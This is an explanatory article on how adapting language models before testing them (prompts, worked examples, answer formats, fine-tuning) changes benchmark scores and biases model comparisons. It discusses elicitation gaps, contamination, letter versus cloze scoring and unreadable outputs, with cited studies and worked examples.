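# Adapting language models before testing them: how preparation for a task changes measured capability and biases comparisons

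## What a benchmark score measures and why preparation matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers, companies and governments use benchmarks to learn what language models can do and to rank them. Adapting a model means preparing it for the benchmark before testing, with a better prompt, a few worked examples or some extra training on similar tasks. The practice exists because a low score has at least two possible causes. The model may lack the skill being tested, or it may have the skill but struggle with the test's format. Models also differ in how well their training has prepared them for a given benchmark, so differences in raw scores partly reflect differences in preparation.

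### How evaluators test a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Surrounding software turns these scores into probabilities. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) count only this function as the model. They treat everything else, including the software that splits text into tokens and the wording of the prompt, as background conditions of the test. They compare these conditions to the lighting in a room where someone is telling Ming vases from forgeries, since bad light worsens the person's results but not their ability to judge vases.

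Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Most models then go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of inputs with the desired outputs. SFT on requests paired with good replies produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no sample replies. The model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic check finds the correct ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 typically get both SFT on curated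 examples of step-by-step reasoning and RLVR in formal domains such as mathematics. An evaluator can use the same two techniques on a much smaller scale to prepare a model for a test.

In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a common, quick method in which a model answers hundreds of questions and a program scores the answers. Scoring is easy when the questions are multiple-choice. Two widely used, automatically scored benchmarks are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

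The evaluator has to turn each question into a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the question. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. None of these prompts changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out these terms and typically used 10 to 100 examples in its few-shot prompts. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the same GPT-3 model scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The paper concedes that a zero-shot test can be "unfairly hard". For example, a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, without a sample, cannot know what the table should include.

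The evaluator then has to extract an answer from the model's output. For a word problem, a program may search the generated text for a final number, and a correct number in an unexpected place counts as wrong. For multiple choice, the evaluator can use the model's probabilities instead of generated text. One method lists the options in the prompt and checks which letter the model makes most probable. A "cloze" evaluation leaves the options out and checks which full answer is the most probable continuation. These details can greatly distort measured capability. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates because of a superficial change in how it formatted its code, which the scoring rule didn't handle. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability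 Enhancement* (2026) points out that the error may come from an accident of sampling, ambiguous wording or a failure to parse the output.

### Skill and task familiarity

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (what someone does on a given occasion). A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models are quick to doubt that a good score reflects competence but slow to doubt that a bad score reflects a lack of it.

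Their main example comes from Hu and Frank's grammar experiments. One way to test whether a model tracks subject-verb agreement is to show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better, 1 or 2. Another is to compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Models often do better on the second test. The first also requires them to answer a question about grammar, and a model can fail at that even if it has the grammatical skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for a false-belief test, a psychological test of whether the test-taker can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. There too, a base model that cannot respond in the required format may still show the competence in its probabilities.

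Such a model lacks what Wang and Heckel (2026) call task familiarity in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. The term refers to how well a model's training has prepared it for a test's format and conventions, apart from the skill being tested.

The line between the two is sometimes blurry. Webb and colleagues found that language models match people on letter-string analogies (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, found that performance fell, and concluded that the models lacked any general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting letter positions, which is a separate skill from analogy and one the models performed badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf, who recount the dispute, suggest that a failure is irrelevant if its cause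 lies in parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. This criterion is sensible but hard to apply without looking inside the model. In practice, an evaluator has to decide what the test is meant to measure before dismissing any part of a failure as unfamiliarity.

### The elicitation gap, and what it does to comparisons

Elicitation is any step that gets a model to show a skill it already has: better prompts, tools, or training. Underelicitation is testing a model in a way that leaves its score below what those skills could earn, and the shortfall is the elicitation gap. Write $S$ for the measured score, $C$ for the score that the model's existing skills would allow, and $G$ for the gap. Then

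$$S = C - G.$$

For two models A and B, subtraction gives

$$S_A - S_B = (C_A - C_B) - (G_A - G_B).$$

The left side is the leaderboard comparison. The first bracket on the right is the comparison people usually want, and the second is the error.

Suppose model A could reach 70 but scores 65, while model B could reach 75 but scores 55. A appears to be 10 points ahead, though B should be 5 ahead. The comparison is off by 15 points, the difference between B's gap of 20 and A's gap of 5. If both gaps had been 20, the scores would have been 50 and 55, both much too low, but B would still have led by 5 because equal gaps don't change the difference between scores. Even with unequal gaps, B stays ahead as long as its gap exceeds A's by less than 5 points. With a gap of 8, for example, B would have scored 67 and led by 2. The closer two models are in true capability, the smaller the difference in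 preparation that can reverse their order.

So someone who only wants a ranking can tolerate a lot of underelicitation if it affects everyone being ranked equally, but often it doesn't. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only a zero-shot prompt. Millière and Rathkopf relate that when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Among models, Brown and colleagues noticed that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size. If the examples mostly brought out skills the models already had, then a zero-shot comparison between a small model and a large one puts the large one at a disadvantage.

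An evaluator can observe $S$ but not $C$ or $G$, so they try a better preparation and check whether $S$ rises. The rise sets a minimum for the earlier gap only if the preparation brought out a skill the model already had instead of teaching it a new one. For GPT-3 on TriviaQA, the minimum would be 6.9 points, the difference between its zero-shot and few-shot scores, but Brown and colleagues explicitly left open whether the model learns from the examples in its prompt or merely recognises a task from its training.

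More questions do not help with any of this. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, start from classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. They argue that language models break this assumption, and for question $i$ they write the observed score $\phi_i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i.$$

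Here $\theta_i$ is the true score on the question, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of its phrasing, $r(h)$ is the effect of settings such as the randomness of sampling, $g(c)$ is the effect of context such as a system prompt, and $\epsilon_i$ is the random error. Only the random error shrinks as the number of questions grows. The effects of phrasing, settings and context are systematic, and the elicitation gap is their combined effect when they lower the score. A narrow confidence interval around model B's score of 55 therefore doesn't establish that B is the weaker model.

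### From shared training sets to undisclosed preparation

For a long time, machine-learning benchmarks came with a sizeable training set as well as a test set. Researchers trained every model on the training set before scoring it on the test set, so preparation was equal almost by default. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) notes that this held for language models throughout the 2010s. Researchers fine-tuned each model on the same supervised data for each benchmark, solely to compare the base models.

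GPT-3 ended the custom of fine-tuning a model on a task before testing it. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid fine-tuning partly because every new task requires thousands of labelled examples or more, and partly because a model trained on narrow data may learn accidental regularities that make it look better on the benchmark than it is at the underlying task. Few-shot prompting became the standard way to adapt a model to a test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity, but observe that it adapts a model only weakly compared with the hundreds of thousands of task examples that newer models are often trained on. A few examples in the prompt cannot make up for such a large difference in training.

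Training data used to be part of the benchmark, but now each developer chooses its own. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) note in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that the resulting mixes vary a great deal and are often proprietary. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collect examples from the technical reports that do exist. Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 influenced benchmark results more subtly, by choosing the data mixtures that led to the best scores.

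Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call these practices "training on the test task", which means training a model with knowledge of the kind of task a benchmark contains, but not on the test questions themselves. They do not regard this as cheating, and compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is more than two kilometres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and other athletes took it up.

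Contamination, unlike training on the test task, means that the training data contains actual test questions or answers, which everyone agrees should not be there. Training on the test task makes $G$ smaller, so the score moves towards what the model's skills would allow, though the training may also improve those skills. Contamination can push the score above that level, because a memorised answer earns a point without any skill. Extra practice for the less prepared models can offset training on the test task, but it does not remove memorised answers from a model that has them. Training on the test task may affect scores more than contamination does. In a study of 56 base models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the advantage of newer models on some benchmarks depended on whether the questions were in multiple-choice form, which leaked questions would not explain.

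The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items that share the logical core of a test question but are worded differently. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and for about 76% of the problems in a set from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

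Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this was a poor control because Olmo 3 had scored near chance on it before fine-tuning. Even when duplicates made up only about 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. A gain that extends to unseen questions on one benchmark but not to other benchmarks looks very much like task familiarity, but this one came from training on duplicates of test questions. An evaluator who finds that a model does suspiciously well on one benchmark may be unable to tell whether the cause is task familiarity or duplicates in the training data, and may have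 to allow for both.

### Three purposes of a score

Whether model A's 10-point lead over B is an error depends on what the scores are for. A hospital that will install one of the two exactly as it comes, with the same prompts that the evaluator used, should pick A. The 20 points that B could gain from preparation don't help a hospital that won't prepare it. Direct evaluation, which means testing a model with no task-specific training first, is therefore the right way to measure performance as released. Zhang and colleagues accept it for this purpose, although they criticize it as a way to compare models. The test does have to resemble the intended use. If the hospital's staff will write long, careful prompts with examples, a bare zero-shot score doesn't measure the performance they will get.

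A company that plans to fine-tune whichever model it chooses needs to know each model's potential, the performance it reaches after a stated amount of task-specific training, because the model that scores highest before training may not score highest afterward. To compare potential, every candidate should get the same preparation, a procedure Zhang and colleagues call train-before-test. Zhang's blog post on the work, *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares direct evaluation to giving students an exam without preparation when some of them happen to have taken a course that overlaps with it. The amount of training must be stated because potential after a thousand examples and potential after a hundred thousand are different quantities, and two models could in principle rank differently on them.

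Some tests aim to measure the most a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, wants tests for dangerous capabilities to probe the upper limit of a model's abilities, since an underestimate could make an unsafe model look safe. For this purpose, testers prepare each model separately, using whatever prompts, tools or training work best on it. Even their best effort may miss some capabilities. *The Elicitation Game* observes that people have in many cases drawn out latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's release.

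The three kinds of score are not comparable. Comparing one model after weeks of careful elicitation with another tested without any serves none of these purposes, and it is easy to do by accident when the two scores come from different publications.

### What it is for a model to have a capability

"Capability", and therefore $C$, has no single meaning until the evaluator has chosen one of these purposes, and researchers use the word in incompatible ways. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This definition rules out an elicitation gap, since a new prompt makes a new protocol and so a new capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) follows a tradition from psychology in which a capability is a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. A score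 can misestimate that property, so an elicitation gap is possible.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks that nobody can presently defend the claim that the hidden property is a real thing inside the model when the ability is as complex as reasoning. He prefers an older view from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, in which a term like "reasoning" gets its meaning from how the ability relates to the tasks it should show up in and the other abilities it should go along with. An evaluator therefore cannot establish $C$ with a single benchmark, because results on related benchmarks also have to fit together.

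Harding and Sharadin offer the most detailed definition of capability for our purposes, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted it. Roughly, a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions under which, reliably across the relevant questions, the model succeeds at the task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This "trying" involves no will or intention. Harding and Sharadin propose testing for it by changing the input. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters, and stay the same when only the wording changes.

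If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the correct sum. It also prints 57 for 24 + 34, so it was not adding, and its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. A model that has memorised test answers fails in much the same way when the evaluator asks unseen questions. Under the definition, then, success due to contamination does not count as capability. And because the definition requires only that *some* set of conditions exists, failure on a bad prompt does not rule a capability out.

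This generous sense of capability suits evaluations that look for the most a model can do. For performance as released, Harding and Sharadin have a narrower notion, deployment-specific ability, for which the evaluator holds fixed whatever the user won't be able to change. Equal fine-tuning fits less neatly because, they say, a fine-tuned model is strictly speaking a new model. Its success is only indirect evidence about the old one, though decent evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training.

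Even with the purpose settled, testers still have some choice about how strictly to define "reliably". *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) puts each question to a model in several paraphrases and reports the share of questions it gets right under at least one wording and the share it gets right under all of them. The two figures are far apart, with ordinary accuracy in between. Jo and Wilson would average over the natural ways of phrasing each question. Each of these is a defensible reading of "what the model can do", which is why *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't say how the tester elicited the capability is a claim about one test configuration.

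Researchers disagree about what makes a comparison between models fair. Harding and Sharadin reject testing all models under the same conditions, because the same prompt may hinder one model and suit another. They would have the evaluator find the best conditions for each model separately. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend the same fine-tuning for all. If the fine-tuning is ample, the two positions are closer than they look, since each model ends up near the best it can do on the task. With only a little fine-tuning, the objection still applies, because identical preparation can leave some models further from their best than others.

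## Checking whether an unfamiliar format is lowering the score

Before adapting a model, an evaluator can find out with fairly little work whether a test's format is lowering the model's score. The first checks need only the outputs the test has already produced. The one that takes the most work is rerunning the test in a different format.

### Reading and counting the failures

The easiest check is to read some of the wrong answers. The model may have made a plain mistake, but it may also have put the right answer where the scoring program didn't check, or reached the output limit before giving an answer. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per output, 49 of 450 Qwen outputs (about 11%) on MATH, a set of competition problems, ended without a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 DeepSeek outputs (about 2%). These outputs couldn't earn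 a point even if the mathematics in them was good. When the DeepSeek models had 8,192 tokens for the same questions, none of them ran out.

Deciding whether the model is at fault for an unreadable answer takes some judgment. On multiple-choice questions, *ABCD* (2026) extracted an answer from about 98% of most models' outputs, and the failures came mainly from formatting slips such as missing spaces. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) attributes its unreadable outputs to the models. In 47% of them the model gave several contradictory answers, in 31% it buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and in 22% it did something pathological, like repeating a character endlessly. The study then excludes these outputs when it calculates accuracy, which seems wrong, because if the model is at fault, excluding them overstates its accuracy.

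After reading a sample, the evaluator should count the unreadable outputs for each model separately, because the rates can differ widely. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the scoring program failed to read 47.4% of the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 3.3% of the answers from a Gemma-3 model of similar size. On the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions, it failed to read 98.7% of the answers from the smallest EuroLLM model and almost none from the next larger model.

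Unreadable answers can also create false improvements. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested models on compressed text, and several seemed to do better on science and mathematics questions when their outputs were shorter. But the program could also read more of the shorter outputs. For one Gemma model, the share it could read rose from 49% to 88%. The study therefore reports a gain only where the program could read at least 95% of the uncompressed outputs, and 45 of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and setting fell below that threshold.

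The evaluator can work out whether the unreadable answers could change a ranking. Let $S$ be a model's score with unreadable answers counted as wrong, $f$ the share of answers that were unreadable, and $r$ the share of those that were in fact right. The corrected score is $S + rf$. If $r$ is the same for models A and B, they tie when

$$r^* = \frac{S_A - S_B}{f_B - f_A}.$$

Suppose A scores 65% with 2% unreadable, and B scores 55% with 27% unreadable. Then $r^*$ is 10/25, or 0.4. B got about 75% of its readable answers right (55 out of 73). Unless the unreadable ones came mostly from the hardest questions, B could easily have got 40% of those right too, which would erase A's lead.

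*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) calculates this threshold for models answering illustrated questions in Indian languages. It also rescores the unreadable answers as wrong, as missing, as lucky guesses and as all correct. One model, Aya-Vision-8B, lost 13.2 points more in Dravidian languages than in Indo-Aryan ones. About two-thirds of that difference depended on how the researchers scored the unreadable answers. For most of the other models, some gap remained under every reasonable way of scoring them.

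### Chance scores and favourite letters

A model can produce readable answers and still be guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25% on average. The standard error of a guesser's score on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / n}$, or about 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 questions, so any score between roughly 22% and 28% is consistent with guessing. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, reports that Pythia-6.7B scored 24.9% on 1,000 questions from ARC-Easy. This score alone doesn't show that the model knows no science, because it could know the science and be unable to use the answer letters.

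A score well below chance is stranger, because random guessing would do better. Evaluators usually suspect a scoring program that discards answers, but *CAVEWOMAN* reports below-chance scores for Qwen3.5-9B on three benchmarks, and unreadable outputs do not explain those scores. In such cases, the evaluator has to look for another cause.

A model can score at chance because it always chooses the same letter. To detect this, the evaluator can count how often the model picks each letter, then calculate accuracy separately for the questions where A is right, where B is right, and so on. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024), the 2019 model GPT-2 was right nearly every time when the answer was A and almost never otherwise.

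Most benchmarks spread the right answers over the letters, which keeps a model that favors one letter near chance. When a benchmark doesn't, the preference can look like skill. HaluEval asks a model to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one, and in its released form the correct answer always comes first. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found that SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, scored 97.5% on it but only 0.5% when they reversed the options. TinyLlama-1.1B showed the opposite preference, scoring 18.8% in the original order and 80.2% in reverse.

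Evaluators can cancel the effect of a model's preference for certain answer positions by rotating the options so that each one appears once in every position, and averaging the scores. This does not recover the skill that the preference hides. A model that always answers A will average exactly 25% on four-option questions, regardless of what it knows.

### One question in two formats

To detect the skill, the evaluator has to pose the question in a way that doesn't require the model to answer with a letter. Gu and colleagues illustrate the two main formats with a school question about whether Earth's core is mostly made of basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

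In the multiple-choice format, the model is right if B is the most probable of the four letters. In the cloze format, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator tries each option after it, so the model is right if "iron" is the most probable option. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.3, but gives the word "iron" 0.2 and "basalt" 0.01. It is wrong in the multiple-choice format and right in the cloze format.

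Cloze scoring has to allow for length. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to lose. Evaluators therefore often divide the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length in tokens or characters:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{length}(a)}.$$

Another correction is $\ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid u)}$, where $u$ is the word "Answer:" without any question. It helps answers that are improbable in any context, such as "whirlpool bath" compared with "bathtub". Gu and colleagues found that using one fixed rule for each benchmark lowered scores very little compared with choosing the best rule for each model. No rule works for a question with "none of the above" among its options, because the cloze format leaves the other options out of the prompt.

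They then scored 15 base models in both formats, with five worked examples in each prompt. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | ARC-Easy, letters | ARC-Easy, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 24.9 | 72.6 | 26.6 | 44.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3 | 80.6 | 27.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 70.6 | 84.0 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 85.0 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 56.2 |
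| Llama3-8B | 92.4 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 97.7 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 69.0 |

Llama2-7B beats Falcon-7B by 45 points on ARC-Easy when the models answer by letter, but by only 3.4 points with cloze scoring. Falcon had nearly as much of the knowledge but apparently could not use the letters. Cloze scoring, however, makes the strongest models look weaker than they are. During its training, OLMo-7B-0424 went from being underrated by the lettered format to being underrated by cloze scoring. Its lettered score on MMLU stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, and later overtook its cloze score.

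Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping the better score. They won't accommodate a model that works only with, say, numbered options, because they want a common standard that encourages models to handle any reasonable input. Harding and Sharadin go much further and advise finding the best conditions for each model. Other evaluators choose the format by the type of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and has instruction-tuned models write out an answer. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) also prefers cloze scoring for base models, since they typically need worked examples before they answer with letters.

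Which format scores higher also depends on the kind of question. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the formats on eight benchmarks with 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and no worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, where models choose the likeliest continuation of a passage, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze scoring. The researchers' explanation is that language models are trained to continue passages, while a question like "which of the following is renewable?" makes little sense without the options. Even with ten worked examples, the worse format often still scored lower. A model that does better on HellaSwag without letters is therefore not necessarily unusually bad at using them. A stronger sign is a difference between formats that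 is much larger than other models show on the same benchmark.

The format can affect whether a change to a model seems to help or harm it. Abbas and colleagues studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. On HaluEval, quantizing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits raised its score by 9.8 points under one cloze scoring rule and 0.8 under another, but lowered it by 13.6 points when the model answered by letter. Part of the reason is that quantization changed which answer positions the models favoured. Across 64 such comparisons, the effects measured in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas noise would have reduced it only to about 0.77 if both formats had measured the same effects. Rotating the options barely improved the agreement, so the formats must differ in more than how strongly a preference for certain letters affects the score.

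### Why newer models did better with letters

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a change of format to explain a difference between generations of models. Among the 56 base models they studied, those from after November 2023 beat older ones on MMLU by about 7 points after adjusting for pretraining compute. Models normally answer MMLU questions by choosing a letter. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally used cloze scoring on the leaderboard the study followed, the newer models had no significant lead.

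When the researchers rewrote ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag as lettered questions, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 percentage points in accuracy. After all the models received the same fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, the differences fell to 1.4 points or less and were no longer significant. The researchers then made the opposite change to MMLU, switching it from lettered questions to cloze scoring. The newer models' lead shrank from about 7 points to less than 1, which was also not significant.

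The pattern fits a skill at using lettered options much better than it fits greater knowledge or memorised answers. If the newer models had known more, they should have led in both formats. Memorising ARC or HellaSwag questions with their answers should also have put them ahead under cloze scoring, because it should have made the text of the right answer more probable.

However, a leaked copy of MMLU might contain the answer letters, and a model could have memorised "B" without the word "iron". But general practice on multiple-choice questions wouldn't teach the older models those letters, so a lead that came from memorisation should have survived the fine-tuning.

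Cloze scoring may also miss real progress. In Gu and colleagues' results, Llama3-8B beats Llama2-13B on ARC-Challenge by 12 points when models answer with letters and by less than 1 point when they don't. The fine-tuning result suggests otherwise, because the newer models' lead also disappeared with letters once every model had practised. But that finding concerns averages over groups of models, so it doesn't rule out contamination in any particular model.

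### Extra demands hide more in smaller models

Using letters is an example of what psychologists call an auxiliary task demand, a difficulty in a test that is separate from the ability the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families.

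They measured each of four abilities with a demanding method and an easier one. For analogies between grids of digits, and for trick questions, the demanding method required the model to write the answer, while the easier one only required it to assign the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. For predicting the last word of a passage, and for telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the demanding method used a prompt to ask the model a question about language, and the easier one read the model's probabilities directly.

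For the tasks with right and wrong answers, they defined the demand gap as a difference in log odds:

$$D = \ln\frac{p_{\text{easy}}}{1-p_{\text{easy}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{hard}}}{1-p_{\text{hard}}},$$

where $p_{\text{easy}}$ and $p_{\text{hard}}$ are the accuracies under the less and the more demanding method. A model that scores 80% and 50% has a gap of about 1.4. For word prediction they used the difference in the log probability of the right word.

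The gap shrank significantly with model size for analogies ($p = 0.009$), word prediction ($p = 0.005$) and, narrowly, grammar ($p = 0.046$). The effect of size was not significant for the trick questions, where larger models weren't generally better because they were strongly biased toward the tempting wrong answer. The Pythia models also showed little change with size on several tasks. Hu and Frank then tested ten checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction. On both tasks, the ability appeared earlier in training when they used the less demanding method.

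Guessing may account for some of the gap on analogies. A model that picks among a few answers at random will get some right, while one that writes random digits will get almost none, so a very weak model would show a gap without having any hidden ability. The grammar task avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% with either method, but its result is the least certain statistically. The word-prediction result is stronger and does not depend on guessing. If the overall pattern is right, a demanding format makes a large model's advantage over a small one look bigger than it is.

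More recent results suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Abbas and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on ARC-Easy. The two smaller SmolLM2 models fell to chance with letters, while the largest did better with letters than with cloze scoring, much as Hu and Frank would predict. But Qwen2.5-0.5B also did better with letters, and TinyLlama-1.1B, about twice its size, fell to chance. Differences in training presumably matter too, and an evaluator can't assume that a format lowers the scores of two models of the same size equally.

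### Comparing models with people

People face auxiliary demands too, though often different ones. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a way of handling them from developmental psychology. Babies may drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, even if they know something about gravity. Psychologists therefore used a test that didn't require babies to use their hands. The babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, showing that they expected unsupported things to fall. Firestone calls for similarly "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines, in which the tester makes allowance for the obstacles each side faces. For example, if an image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, the tester could give a person the same list instead of letting them describe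 the picture freely.

Removing an obstacle sometimes confirms that the ability is missing. Chimpanzees that live among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

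Lampinen retested models on nested clauses and found the opposite. After seeing a few examples, the models matched or outperformed the people. Millière and Rathkopf add that this held even for sentences more deeply nested than those the people were given.

Needing help is a real limitation for someone who will use the model without examples. It is weaker evidence that models are less capable than people, because the people in the study had instructions and practice. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a double standard in such comparisons. When people lose track of long nested sentences, linguists tend to blame their memory rather than their grammar, but a model's mistakes may count against its grammar. A fair tester would treat these mistakes the same way for both.

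The reply is stronger when the help does part of the task. In the n-back test of working memory, people see a series of letters and judge whether the current one matches the letter $n$ places earlier. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) had models write out the last few letters at each step, and their accuracy rose significantly. But people in the usual experiment have no time to recite the letters, so the models were no longer taking the same test, and the researchers included the result only for comparison. A fair comparison should explain the task to both people and models without doing any of it for them.

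### What each check can and cannot establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading failed outputs | Why a given answer earned no point | How common the problem is, if the sample is small |
| Counting unreadable answers | How many points are in doubt | How many of those answers were right |
| Comparing with chance | That the score gives no evidence of the skill | Whether the skill is missing or hidden |
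| Looking for a favourite letter | That position influences the answers | What the model would score without the preference |
| Changing the format | That the first format hid some ability | That the second format hid none |

A model can pass all five checks and still score below its ability for reasons that have little to do with format. Millière and Rathkopf describe two such reasons. First, a reasoning model may fail a problem when the evaluator limits how much working it can write, but solve the same problem when it can write more. Second, one process inside a model may interfere with another. In experiments on small networks learning modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), a network had already learned a general method, but its memorised answers still interfered with that method on new problems.

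## Adapting a model by prompts, examples and tools

When a test's format or limits seem to be lowering a model's score, the easiest fixes leave the model's weights unchanged. The evaluator can reword the prompt, add worked examples to it, let the model write more before it answers, or give the model tools. For many commercial models, these are the only fixes available because the developers don't release the weights.

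### Examples, wording and layout

A model's output depends on the whole prompt, so worked examples affect how it answers the next question. If three solved questions each end with a single letter, the model will probably end its answer to the fourth that way too. Examples can therefore correct the form of an answer or where it appears. They can also clarify details that the instruction leaves vague, such as how far to round a number. They help much less when the model doesn't know the subject, because three solved chemistry questions cover very little of what it would need to know to answer others.

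Wording and layout matter too, including details that would make no difference to a person. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites one study in which format changes that kept the meaning moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. In another study it cites, the best template for one model often wasn't the best for a different model, even in the same family. Chat models are also sensitive to the chat template, the set of special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. A model that learned to answer with these markers present may ramble or continue the question when they are missing. Using the developer's template fixes this.

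Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much a prompt's layout alone can change a model's score. They kept the instruction from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework that typically gives every model the same prompt on each benchmark, but let DSPy, a program for building prompts, lay it out differently. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 40.4% to 55.8%, while GPT-4o fell from 45.5% to 41.7%. The new layout therefore turned GPT-4o's 5-point lead into a 14-point deficit. When layout has such a large effect, the evaluator should check whether the scoring program failed to read some of the answers.

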